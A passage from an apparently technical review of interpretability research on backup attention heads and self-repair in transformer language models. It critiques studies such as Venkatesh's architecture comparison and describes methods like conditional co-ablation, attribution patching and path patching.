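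Rivière and Trott disabled two of the 24 heads (8%) in the 14M model but only six of the 384 (1.6%) in the 410M model, which could partly explain why the effect was smaller in the larger model. The way they chose the six may also have contributed. They picked heads that attended to the right word across several kinds of sentence, and they point out that these need not be the heads that matter most for the sentences they tested. The six heads had more general attention patterns than the two in the 14M model, yet disabling them had less effect, so attention patterns alone are a poor guide to which heads a larger model needs.

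### Grouped-query attention

In the strongest challenge to the claim, *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention layers predicts the concentration of its circuits better than the model's size does. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and values determine what it can copy. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. This sharing reduces the memory the model needs when generating text. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, so the argument matters for frontier models.

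Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which use grouped-query attention. He ranked heads by how much removing each one hurt performance on a task, then removed them in that order until performance had fallen by 80%. The tasks were IOI, copying in sequences of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. He tested recall first on the facts each model knew, then on only those that all three models in a family knew.

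| Model | Ablations for IOI | Ablations for copying | Ablations for facts the model knows | Ablations for facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh found that Pythia-160M could not do the copying task, so its entry for that task is not a sign of redundancy. In the remaining entries, Qwen2.5 models needed one to six ablations, while Pythia models often needed dozens. The Qwen2.5 numbers hardly change between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with backup growing steadily with model size.

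#### Counting heads in the two families

Each ablation removes one head in Pythia, but in Qwen2.5 it removes a key-value head and the output of every query head that depends on it (six in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two). For example, the five highest-ranked heads for IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, which all depend on the same key-value head. Removing any one of them has the same effect, so they count as one finding.

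If we count query heads instead, the IOI comparison reverses at the larger sizes. Venkatesh's single ablation removes 1.8% of the query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while his two ablations remove 0.5% of the heads in Pythia-1.4B. For Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the figures are 0.9% and 0.3%. The contrast remains for facts shared by the family, which required removing 13% of the heads in Pythia-1.4B and 9% in Pythia-6.9B. For copying, the answer depends on how many different key-value heads the six Qwen2.5 ablations affected, which could be from one to six.

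This way of counting is not necessarily better, because a key-value head is a bottleneck and damaging it affects the whole group. But each query head has its own attention pattern and output, so a researcher can ablate it there without removing the whole group. Doing so would test whether heads within a group can replace each other, which Venkatesh's experiment cannot show.

#### Damage from the first layer

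In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both IOI and factual recall is in layer 0, the first attention layer. All later layers depend on its output, so damage there could disrupt almost any task.

| Model | IOI logit difference, before and after one ablation | Location of top IOI head | Location of top head for facts | Fall in factual accuracy without layer 0 attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
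| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 to −0.146 | Layer 23 | Layer 4 | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 to −1.030 | Layer 0 | Layer 0 | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 to 0.082 | Layer 0 | Layer 0 | 92.8% |

As controls, Venkatesh removed heads from other layers. Removing a random head from a middle layer did not harm IOI, and removing heads from other layers did not harm factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This shows that zeroing a head does not always break the model, but not that the layer 0 damage is specific to the task. To show that, Venkatesh would need to measure ordinary text prediction, or an unrelated task, after the layer 0 ablation, and he reports neither.

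His results give some reason to suspect that the ablation causes general damage. In each of the two larger models, the top head for IOI and the top head for factual recall depend on the same key-value head. Tracking names in a sentence has little in common with recalling a capital city, so it seems unlikely that one key-value head contains both circuits. More plausibly, it does something most tasks need, such as early processing of the tokens. The ablation also sets values to zero, which is the riskiest of the common ablation methods.

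This objection applies less to the copying results. The heads with the strongest induction patterns in the larger Qwen2.5 models are in the middle of the network, not in layer 0, and they are different from the top IOI heads. The copying results are therefore better evidence of a difference between the families, although the exact number of heads involved is unclear.

#### Whether the architecture is responsible

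Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenization and training methods, as well as in their attention layers. Venkatesh also phrased the factual prompts as questions for Qwen2.5 and as unfinished sentences for Pythia. He acknowledges that separating architecture from training would require matched models with and without grouped-query attention, but considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. With only one family of each kind, any other difference between them could explain the results equally well.

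Another problem with the IOI scores is that most of these models barely solved the task on his sentences. The average logit difference in Pythia was between 0.29 and 0.55, or odds of less than 2 to 1 in favour of the right name. In the original IOI study, GPT-2 small reached 3.56. Removing 80% of such a weak preference takes a change of less than half a logit, so a few ablations may be enough whether or not the model has backups.

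Some of the factual recall results also contradict each other. One passage gives the number of ablations Qwen2.5-0.5B needs as eight, while the results table and another passage give it as one. Venkatesh argues that factual recall changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, collapsing to a single bottleneck. The move from layer 4 to layer 0 supports some change, but the number of ablations supports it only if eight is correct. The paper also reports the same 97.2% fall in accuracy for removing one key-value head from layer 0 and for removing the layer's attention entirely.

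Standard attention can have bottlenecks too. Removing layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B reduced its accuracy to zero on the facts it knew, although removing any single layer did at most 30% damage on the facts that all three Pythia models knew. Venkatesh concludes that circuits in standard models vary with the difficulty of the input, while Qwen2.5 circuits stay the same. However, if the layer 0 ablation causes general damage, we would see the same stability in Qwen2.5 whether or not its circuits vary.

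The Pythia results are useful evidence about size even without the comparison. Between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of ablations needed to break performance rose for IOI, copying and shared facts, but fell from 36 to 4 for the facts each model knew. As a share of all heads, it fell in every case, for example from 5.7% to 2.7% for copying. Larger models therefore usually seem harder to break by number of heads but easier to break by share, so neither trend alone is enough to establish whether backup has grown.

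### Whether the right heads were removed

Removing a familiar kind of head may also have little effect on a larger model because that model relies on a different kind. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examines this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It focuses on few-shot learning, in which a model sees several examples of a task in its prompt, such as words paired with their opposites, and then answers a new case.

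More recent work suggests that this ability comes from function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task as a whole, rather than from induction heads, as researchers had thought. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with shuffled answers, so the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. The more this raised the model's score for the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

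Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct but related. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% of all heads. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry task information. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the 1% to 20% of heads with the highest induction scores, but kept any that were in the top 2% of function-vector heads. They also removed the heads with the highest function-vector scores while keeping the top 2% of induction heads.

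In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still reduced accuracy substantially. The two effects were similar in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them grew with model size. Someone who assumes that induction heads drive few-shot learning could mistake this pattern for growing backup, when few-shot learning in the larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads.

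This study removes the same percentage of heads from each model, which avoids the problem of removing a fixed number. But its result does not account for Wang's, because Wang tested the copying of random tokens, where a representation of a task should be of little use. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this than function-vector heads, although the difference shrank with size. Whether induction heads look important therefore depends on the behaviour being measured.

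These results don't rule out backup either, because the ablation left in place the function-vector heads, which are the heads most likely to compensate for missing induction heads. Measuring the direct effects of the function-vector heads before and after the ablation would help show whether they compensate. An increase would mean that compensation explains some of the ablation's small effect, while no change would mean that these heads were already contributing just as much before the ablation. The reverse experiment, which ablates function-vector heads and keeps induction heads, is clearer, since it shows that induction heads cannot fully replace function-vector heads.

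### Evidence from larger models

Most studies that compare model sizes stop at around 7 billion parameters. Wang built a map of Pythia-6.9B but could not ablate its groups of heads, because loading the model required about 55 GB of memory and his machine had 45 GB.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, removed heads from a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. They first recorded how active each head was as the model generated its reasoning. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much of the information in this activity was available only from the two together (joint information) and how much was available from either one alone (shared information). When they then removed heads cumulatively, reasoning accuracy fell most for the heads that scored highest on joint information, moderately for random heads,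 and least for the heads that scored highest on shared information.

Heads are therefore not interchangeable at this size, and a good ranking can still identify the ones that matter. Heads whose information is available elsewhere are plausibly the easiest to lose, although the scores measure only how strongly heads are active, not what they write. But cumulative removal can eliminate a head and its backups together, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing a single head. It also doesn't show whether a smaller model would have lost more.

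In the best-known circuit analysis of a much larger model, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. According to Venkatesh's summary, standard techniques still worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing. This is encouraging for using circuit methods on large models, but a case study of one model can't show how backup changes with size, and Chinchilla is also old by current standards.

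### What a decisive test would need

A proper test would start with models that differ only in size, sharing training data, tokenizer, training method and type of attention. They would also perform about equally well on the chosen task before any ablation. The Pythia models come close to meeting these conditions. To test Venkatesh's explanation, researchers would also need pairs of models of the same size, trained identically except that only one uses grouped-query attention. They should ablate individual query heads as well as whole key-value heads in those pairs.

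The researchers would then remove equal shares of the heads from each model, as Yin and Steinhardt did, and plot how the damage grows with the share removed. They should choose the heads by the same method in every model, preferably one that measures what the heads contribute to the answer and not only where they attend. Reporting the number of heads removed as well as the share would show whether the conclusion depends on which of the two is used.

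Checking for general damage requires comparing each ablation with an ablation of random heads from the same layers, and measuring ordinary text prediction and performance on at least one unrelated task. Without these checks, a model broken by the ablation can be mistaken for one with a very concentrated circuit. For large groups of heads like the one Wang found in Pythia-2.8B, a layer may not have enough other heads for a fair comparison, so the groups would have to be smaller.

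Even a well-controlled comparison of damage would show only whether heads become more or less expendable as models grow. To test whether backup is the reason, researchers would have to measure self-repair in each model, as Rushing and Nanda did, and check whether the heads that compensate were already active before the removal. If backup grows with size, heads that were nearly inactive in the intact model should replace a larger fraction of the lost contribution in larger models.

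## Finding heads that matter only after others are removed

Measuring self-repair shows that something compensated for a removed head, but not which component. To identify it, researchers have to keep that head removed and test the others again. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way, but they already knew what a name mover does and could look for heads that had started doing the same. Later methods are meant to find backups even when researchers don't know their function in advance.

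### Conditional co-ablation

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a primary set, a group of heads that the researcher already believes produce the behaviour. For IOI, these are the three name movers. Every other head is a candidate, and the researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
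3. Remove the whole primary set, then each candidate as well, and record how the logits change compared with removing only the primary set.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 3.

As a formula, the score of a candidate u for a primary set S is:

growth(u) = size(z_S − z_Su) − size(z − z_u)

Here z stands for the intact model's logits, z_u for the logits without u, z_S for the logits without the primary set, and z_Su for the logits without either. The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability p_i that the intact model gives to each token i:

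size(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²

Here, v_i is the change in token i's logit and v̄ is the weighted average change. The researcher then averages the sizes over prompts. For example, suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 50%. Suppose also that removing a head lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 0.1 in the intact model and by 1 after the name movers are removed. The two sizes are 0.0025 and 0.25, so the growth is 0.2475.

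The score doesn't use the right answer, so it can detect changes that a logit difference would miss. But it doesn't measure the direction of a change, so a head that becomes more harmful after the removal can score as high as one that becomes more helpful. It also doesn't distinguish silent backups from active duplicates. In the invented five-head model, removing D reveals its silent backup E, but removing B reveals C, which was already active. To tell these apart, the researcher still has to check each candidate's direct effect in the intact model.

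### What tests on the intact model can miss

The main theoretical result in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is that some common measurements of the intact model cannot distinguish a perfectly silent backup from an irrelevant head. The proof constructs a small model with one head of each kind:

output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

The primary set normally supplies the signal w. The switch q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is the backup's activity. Another head, n, is as active as the backup but has no connection to the output.

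In the intact model, q is 1, so the formula multiplies b by zero. Removing the backup or slightly changing its output has no effect, so its gradient is zero. The same is true of n. Because the two heads have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect, any score calculated from these measurements is the same for both. Removing the primary set changes q to 0, and the backup then supplies all of w. Removing the backup as well eliminates the signal, while removing n still has no effect.

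This result doesn't cover every measurement of an intact model. In GPT-2 small, the documented backups give the right name an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this weight identifies the backups well, but only because the researcher already knows that name movers attend to the right name. Looking for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers also works well on IOI. This requires a known set of primary heads, but no ablation. Real backups are also rarely inactive in an intact model, so the measurements this result doesn't cover have some activity to detect.

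A second result explains why one comparison is enough for a primary set of any size. Two heads interact when the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and larger groups can have further interactions that no smaller group shows. With three name movers, a candidate can have seven interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair, and one with all three together. Removing all three name movers changes the candidate's effect on the logits by exactly the sum of these interactions, so the researcher doesn't need to measure each one. However, interactions with opposite signs can cancel in this sum.

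### Recovering the backup name movers

The researchers tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 small. They first measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers.

| Source | Intact model | Without name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

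The name movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. The contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16. A complete account of the repair therefore has to cover heads other than the backups. Two of these are the negative name movers, which probably supply part of the rise by suppressing "Mary" less.

Removing the eight backups alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as little as removing the name movers. Removing both groups together lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single-head losses (0.67) and 2.2 times the sum of the two group losses (0.58). About half of the original logit difference remained, so other heads can also favor the right name.

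The researchers next tested whether the growth score would rank the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate. Ranking the heads at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC | Documented backups in top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal from the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
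| Best gradient estimate from the intact model | 0.665 | 0 |
| Effect of removal once the name movers are gone | 0.758 | 1 |
| Growth between the two | 0.941 | 4 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.984 | 5 to 6 |

Comparing the intact and damaged models is therefore more useful than testing the damaged model alone, where heads that were important all along also rank highly. But the AUC of 0.941 overstates how useful the ranking is, because half of the top eight heads are not documented backups, and finding six of the eight documented backups requires going down to rank 20. The ratio ranks the backups slightly better, but the researchers preferred growth because it is exactly linked to interactions and because a ratio is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

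The result is fairly robust to the choice of ablation. The AUC was higher with mean ablation (0.974) and resample ablation (0.961) than with zero ablation, the default. Preventing the model from rescaling the residual stream after an ablation raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the signal. Sixteen prompts were enough for an AUC of 0.931.

This evaluation could be circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effects after removing the name movers, which favours any method that compares heads before and after that removal. The researchers therefore used only the intact model to build a second reference set of heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little directly. They found five such heads, three of them documented backups. Ranking heads by growth identified these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for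 single ablation.

#### Freezing and completeness

A high ranking doesn't show that a head carries out the repair, so the researchers tested this by removing the name movers and freezing other heads at their outputs from the intact model. A frozen head keeps its normal contribution but cannot increase it. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads by growth lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random sets lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The backups and the high-growth heads therefore both help with the repair. The 0.57 drop is only about half the rise in the backups' direct contribution, presumably because other components compensated again.

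The researchers also measured how closely a circuit's response to losing the name movers matches the full model's. The two responses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, by 0.30 after adding the documented backups, and by 0.24 after adding the top eight heads by growth instead. This is an improvement, but completeness requires a match when any set of heads is removed, and this test covers only one set.

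The weakest of the IOI results compares the top eight directly with the documented backups. The researchers removed the name movers together with one set or the other, and the two resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart per prompt on average. That gap is large for what they call a close match, since removing the documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 on average, and the gap for random sets of eight was 1.24. The effects on the whole output distribution matched better, with a divergence of 0.17 for the top eight and 0.47 for random sets.

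#### Other circuits and models

Documented backups exist only for IOI in GPT-2 small, so other tests need a different standard of success. In one such test, the researchers removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate token heads, using three prompt formats for each. They then froze the remaining heads one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the repair. The growth scores agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For duplicate token heads it was 0.030. Growth therefore poorly predicts how much each head contributes to the repair in these circuits.

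The other test used induction heads in eight models. In each model, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten others and measured how much worse the model became at copying. The table shows this damage for three ways of choosing the ten others, relative to the damage when they are chosen at random.

| Model | Growth | Single ablation | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
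| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

Growth beat random selection in all eight models, but it beat taking the next induction heads in only five. It also beat single ablation in five, once by just 0.01. Any choice of heads that damages copying scores well on this test, whether or not those heads were backups. On IOI, the researchers rejected damage as a criterion for this reason. The results show that the method can run on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but not that it finds backup heads in them.

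### Interaction effects among heads

Removing a primary set is one way to expose a hidden effect. Another is to compare two kinds of patching, the replacement of a component's output with its output on another prompt. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare noising with denoising. Noising is resample ablation, with one head's output taken from a corrupted prompt. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore one head's original output. The difference between the two effects measures how far the head's influence depends on the rest of the model:

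interaction = Y(clean) − Y(clean, head corrupted) − Y(corrupted, head restored) + Y(corrupted)

Y is the logit difference in each of the four runs. For IOI, the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names. Restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any of the other 143 heads did. Corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, because other heads still had the right information. This head therefore ranks 12th under noising, and its interaction is −2.28.

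Denoising, in turn, misses heads that noising finds. The nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads of the IOI circuit all rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them does under denoising. Their signals help only when the heads that use them are also processing the clean prompt. A researcher who uses only one kind of patching will therefore miss part of the circuit.

The two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.51 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task that involves choosing a later year, the correlation fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. These figures suggest that results for single heads can be less reliable in larger models, but they don't show that larger models have more backup, because heads that depend on each other also interact. The correlation also depends on the prompts, and was 0.92 in GPT-2 small when the corrupted IOI prompts only swapped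 the two names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly, and show that its upper limit shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations become more similar.

#### Backups that do not grow

The same study complicates the standard account of the backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight behave much like name movers. If these heads are backups, corrupting one should do more damage when the name movers are also corrupted. But for three of the four (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0), the effect barely changed. Among other documented backups, the effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, 11.2 went from harming the right answer to helping it, and the effects of 10.6 and 11.9 grew slightly.

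This may be consistent with the evidence from conditional co-ablation, which usually sets heads to zero and measures changes to the whole output distribution. For the documented backups, less than 1% of the measured change lies along the difference between the two names, so a head's growth score can rise while its effect on the logit difference stays the same. Its direct effect can also rise while later components offset the increase. Whether a head counts as a backup therefore depends on the measurement, and the list of eight is not a definitive standard for testing discovery methods.

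Interactions can also reverse the measured effect of a large group of heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 1.44. When they had already corrupted the circuit's 26 heads, corrupting the other 118 raised the logit difference by 1.08. The outside heads therefore help the right answer only while the circuit is intact and otherwise hurt it, so a measurement in one state would give the wrong sign for the other.

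#### Joint removal in small trained models

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads. The models learned to sort lists of up to seven numbers, and Ye tested them on longer lists. Some components had large gradients, but removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

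Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that compares it with the average loss from removing a single head, not the sum of those losses. The ten models had 35 heads of this kind, an average of 3.5 per model. For these heads alone, the separate losses in a typical model add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times as large. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points across models. Several models still show clear evidence of redundancy, but whether the same pattern occurs in pretrained language models is an open question.

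Ye calls these components "gradient bloats" because their gradients seem to exaggerate their importance, but the models needed them as a group. The large gradients were a useful sign of this dependence, which the single ablations had missed.

### Gradient methods that correct for repair

Using gradients also takes much less compute than ablation. Attribution patching estimates an ablation's effect on the score by multiplying the change it would make to a component's output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output. Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts give estimates for every component at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two reasons why these estimates can miss important components, and their method, AtP*, corrects for both.

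Gradient-based estimates can miss a head whose attention is saturated. If a head places nearly all of its attention on one token, small changes to its queries or keys barely affect where it attends, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing a query or key can still be a large enough change to move the attention elsewhere. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly after each replacement and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. The recalculation adds less computation than two forward passes.

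The other reason is cancellation, which is closely related to self-repair. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.9, for a net effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the subtraction by about 11%, the estimated effect is zero. To prevent this, AtP* uses a technique called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time ignoring that layer's contribution to the gradient. When it ignores the layer that subtracts 0.9, the estimate becomes 1. AtP* then averages the absolute values of all the estimates.

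The averaging limits the benefit in deep models. In an 80-layer model, if a single layer causes the cancellation, one of the 79 relevant estimates is 1 and the rest are 0. Their average is about 0.013, which is better than zero but well below the true effect of 0.1.

GradDrop can help reveal a working head whose effect later layers cancel, but not a perfectly silent backup, whose gradient in the intact model is zero whichever layer one ignores. GradDrop is the gradient estimate that reached an AUC of 0.665 on the IOI backups. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* also applied it after removing the name movers and took the difference between the two estimates, the AUC rose to 0.938, almost the same as for growth. Comparing the intact and damaged models is therefore useful even without ablating each candidate. In the copying test, however, removing the heads GradDrop chose on the intact models did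 slightly more damage on average than removing those chosen by growth (6.86 against 6.70, counting each model family equally).

Kramár and colleagues also propose a check for missed components. After testing the highest-ranked components individually, they patch random subsets of the rest and use the results to put an upper bound on any missed effect. The check is designed for individual effects, but a subset may contain both a head and its backup. A random half of the heads contains any given pair about 25% of the time, but contains all eleven name movers and backups only about once in 2,048 draws.

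#### How softmax hides important scores

Repair can also occur inside a single head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the softmax, the function that converts a head's attention scores into weights that sum to 1. If one score falls, the weights on other positions must rise. In the paper's example, a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it reads there are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first score shifts all the weight to the second position, and the output remains 1. The output changes only if the first two scores are removed together.

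The gradient has the same problem. If s_j is the weight on position j and g_j is how much reading from that position helps the answer, the gradient with respect to its score is:

s_j × (g_j − Σ s_k g_k)

The sum is the average helpfulness of the positions the head is reading. When all the positions with substantial weights are equally helpful, the difference is close to zero. Each score then appears unimportant, and so does every earlier component that affects it through the head's queries or keys. Removing one score really does have little effect here, unlike in saturated attention, where an actual replacement can have a large effect that the gradient fails to predict.

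GIM addresses this by making the attention weights more even during the backward pass, without changing the model's output. Suppose the three scores are 4, 4 and 0. The third position normally has a weight of 0.9%. Dividing the scores by 2, as Edin and colleagues do, raises it to 6.3%. This extra weight on an unhelpful position in the backward pass makes the gradients on the two useful scores at least three times as large. GIM also treats the rescaling of the residual stream as fixed and halves gradients where the model multiplies two varying quantities, such as queries and keys.

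Edin and colleagues found that in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a head's two largest attention scores together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. Across seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, they report that GIM identified important inputs and components more reliably than other gradient methods. However, the version of AtP* they compared it with included only the attention correction, not GradDrop. Like AtP*, GIM analyses the intact model, so it can correct an underestimate of a working head's importance but still miss a backup head that matters only after others are removed.

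### The cost of testing combinations

Without a primary set, the direct approach is to test combinations of heads. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports about 0.18 seconds per test with 48 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU, and the times below assume that speed.

| Search | Number of tests | Time |
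|---|---|---|
| Every single head | 5,120 | 15 minutes |
| Conditional co-ablation with three primary heads | 10,236 | 30 minutes |
| Every pair | 13.1 million | 27 days |
| Every triple | 22.4 billion | 125 years |

A model with this many heads would be much slower than Llama-3.1-8B, although researchers can run the tests in parallel. Testing every pair would take a lot of compute but is possible with enough GPUs. Testing every triple is not possible, and even that would not cover the eleven name movers and backups in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also conclude that exact searches over interactions are infeasible for current models, and suggest grouping heads by function to narrow the search.

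### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this work because the researcher supplies the primary set. The set can be incomplete, but the heads in it must be correct. On IOI, supplying only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the three lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A search of 5,000 random three-head sets found some that did about as much damage as the name movers and lay at a similar depth. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than chance.

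In a model without documented backups, a researcher wouldn't notice that failure, because the method produces a ranking for any primary set. Ablating one head at a time is also an unreliable way to choose the set, since repair can hide the effect of removing a working head. Measuring direct effects, denoising and GradDrop can all help reveal a masked head like 9.9, which itself writes the answer.

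Earlier heads are harder to find. The previous token head that Wang tested in GPT-2 small works through other heads, so its direct effect is a poor measure of its importance. Denoising tends to miss heads of this kind, and single ablation missed this one. Wang could show that it mattered only because he had already used the model's weights to group it with other heads.

Testing every pair would mean trying each head in turn as a primary set of one. This could find a head with a single backup, but not a function that any one of three heads can perform alone, because the third head would preserve the behaviour after the other two were removed.

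## Testing paths between components instead of heads

Ablating a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it, and any of those components may compensate. A researcher can instead change what the head sends to one component and leave its other effects alone. The unit of analysis is then a path, either a single connection between two components or a chain of them. Many methods treat the model as a graph and call a single connection an edge.

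### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit. It compares two prompts, an IOI sentence and the same sentence with three unrelated names, and takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Choose a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver, which can be the logits or another head's queries, keys or values.
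3. Run the IOI sentence again, but give the receiver the input it would get if the sender had produced its output from the other prompt. Hold all other heads between the two at their original outputs, so that the change reaches the receiver only directly or through MLPs.
4. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. With the logits as the receiver, they found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. They then tested which heads affect the name movers' queries, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Testing the S-inhibition heads' values led them to the duplicate token and induction heads, and testing the induction heads' keys led them to the previous token heads.

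Changing one connection also prevents some self-repair. When the logits are the receiver, later heads still read the original residual stream, so the backup and negative name movers can't respond. Name mover 9.9 therefore stands out in this test, although corrupting its whole output has little effect.

The backups themselves remain hard to see with path patching until the researcher removes the name movers.

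#### Separating the inputs of an induction head

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Suppose a model has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to the residual stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path: through both layers, f₁ alone, f₀ alone, and neither. To test a claim that only some paths matter, the researcher feeds the original text into those paths and unrelated text into the others. If the claim is correct, the output stays the same.

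Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to two induction heads in a small two-layer model. On the standard account, an induction head's query carries the current token, its key carries the token just before each earlier position, which a previous token head supplies, and its value carries the token to copy. They kept only the paths this account requires and measured how much of the heads' effect on the loss remained. A score of 0% means the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every token.

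| Input of the induction heads | Standard account | With extra paths through first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64% | 86% |
| Query | 49% | 73% |
| Key | 53% | 56% |
| All three | 28% | 49% |

The extra paths let any first-layer head pass on information about the relevant token. They considerably improved the explanation of the values and queries but barely improved that of the keys. The standard account is therefore weakest on how these heads locate the position to read from, which ablating whole heads couldn't have shown.

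The same separation is useful for studying redundancy. If a head sends a signal to two components and only one of them can get it elsewhere, the head is redundant for that component but necessary for the other. Ablating the head gives a single number that combines both effects.

### Edge attribution patching

The disadvantage is the number of tests. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 connections, counting each head's queries, keys and values as separate receivers. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has about 39.7 million connections. At the speed that *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports for Llama-3.1-8B, testing all of these connections would take 83 days, while testing the heads would take 15 minutes. There are even more chains of connections. Even if we ignore the division into heads, a signal can pass through or skip each of the 24 attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, which gives 2²⁴,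 or about 16.8 million, routes.

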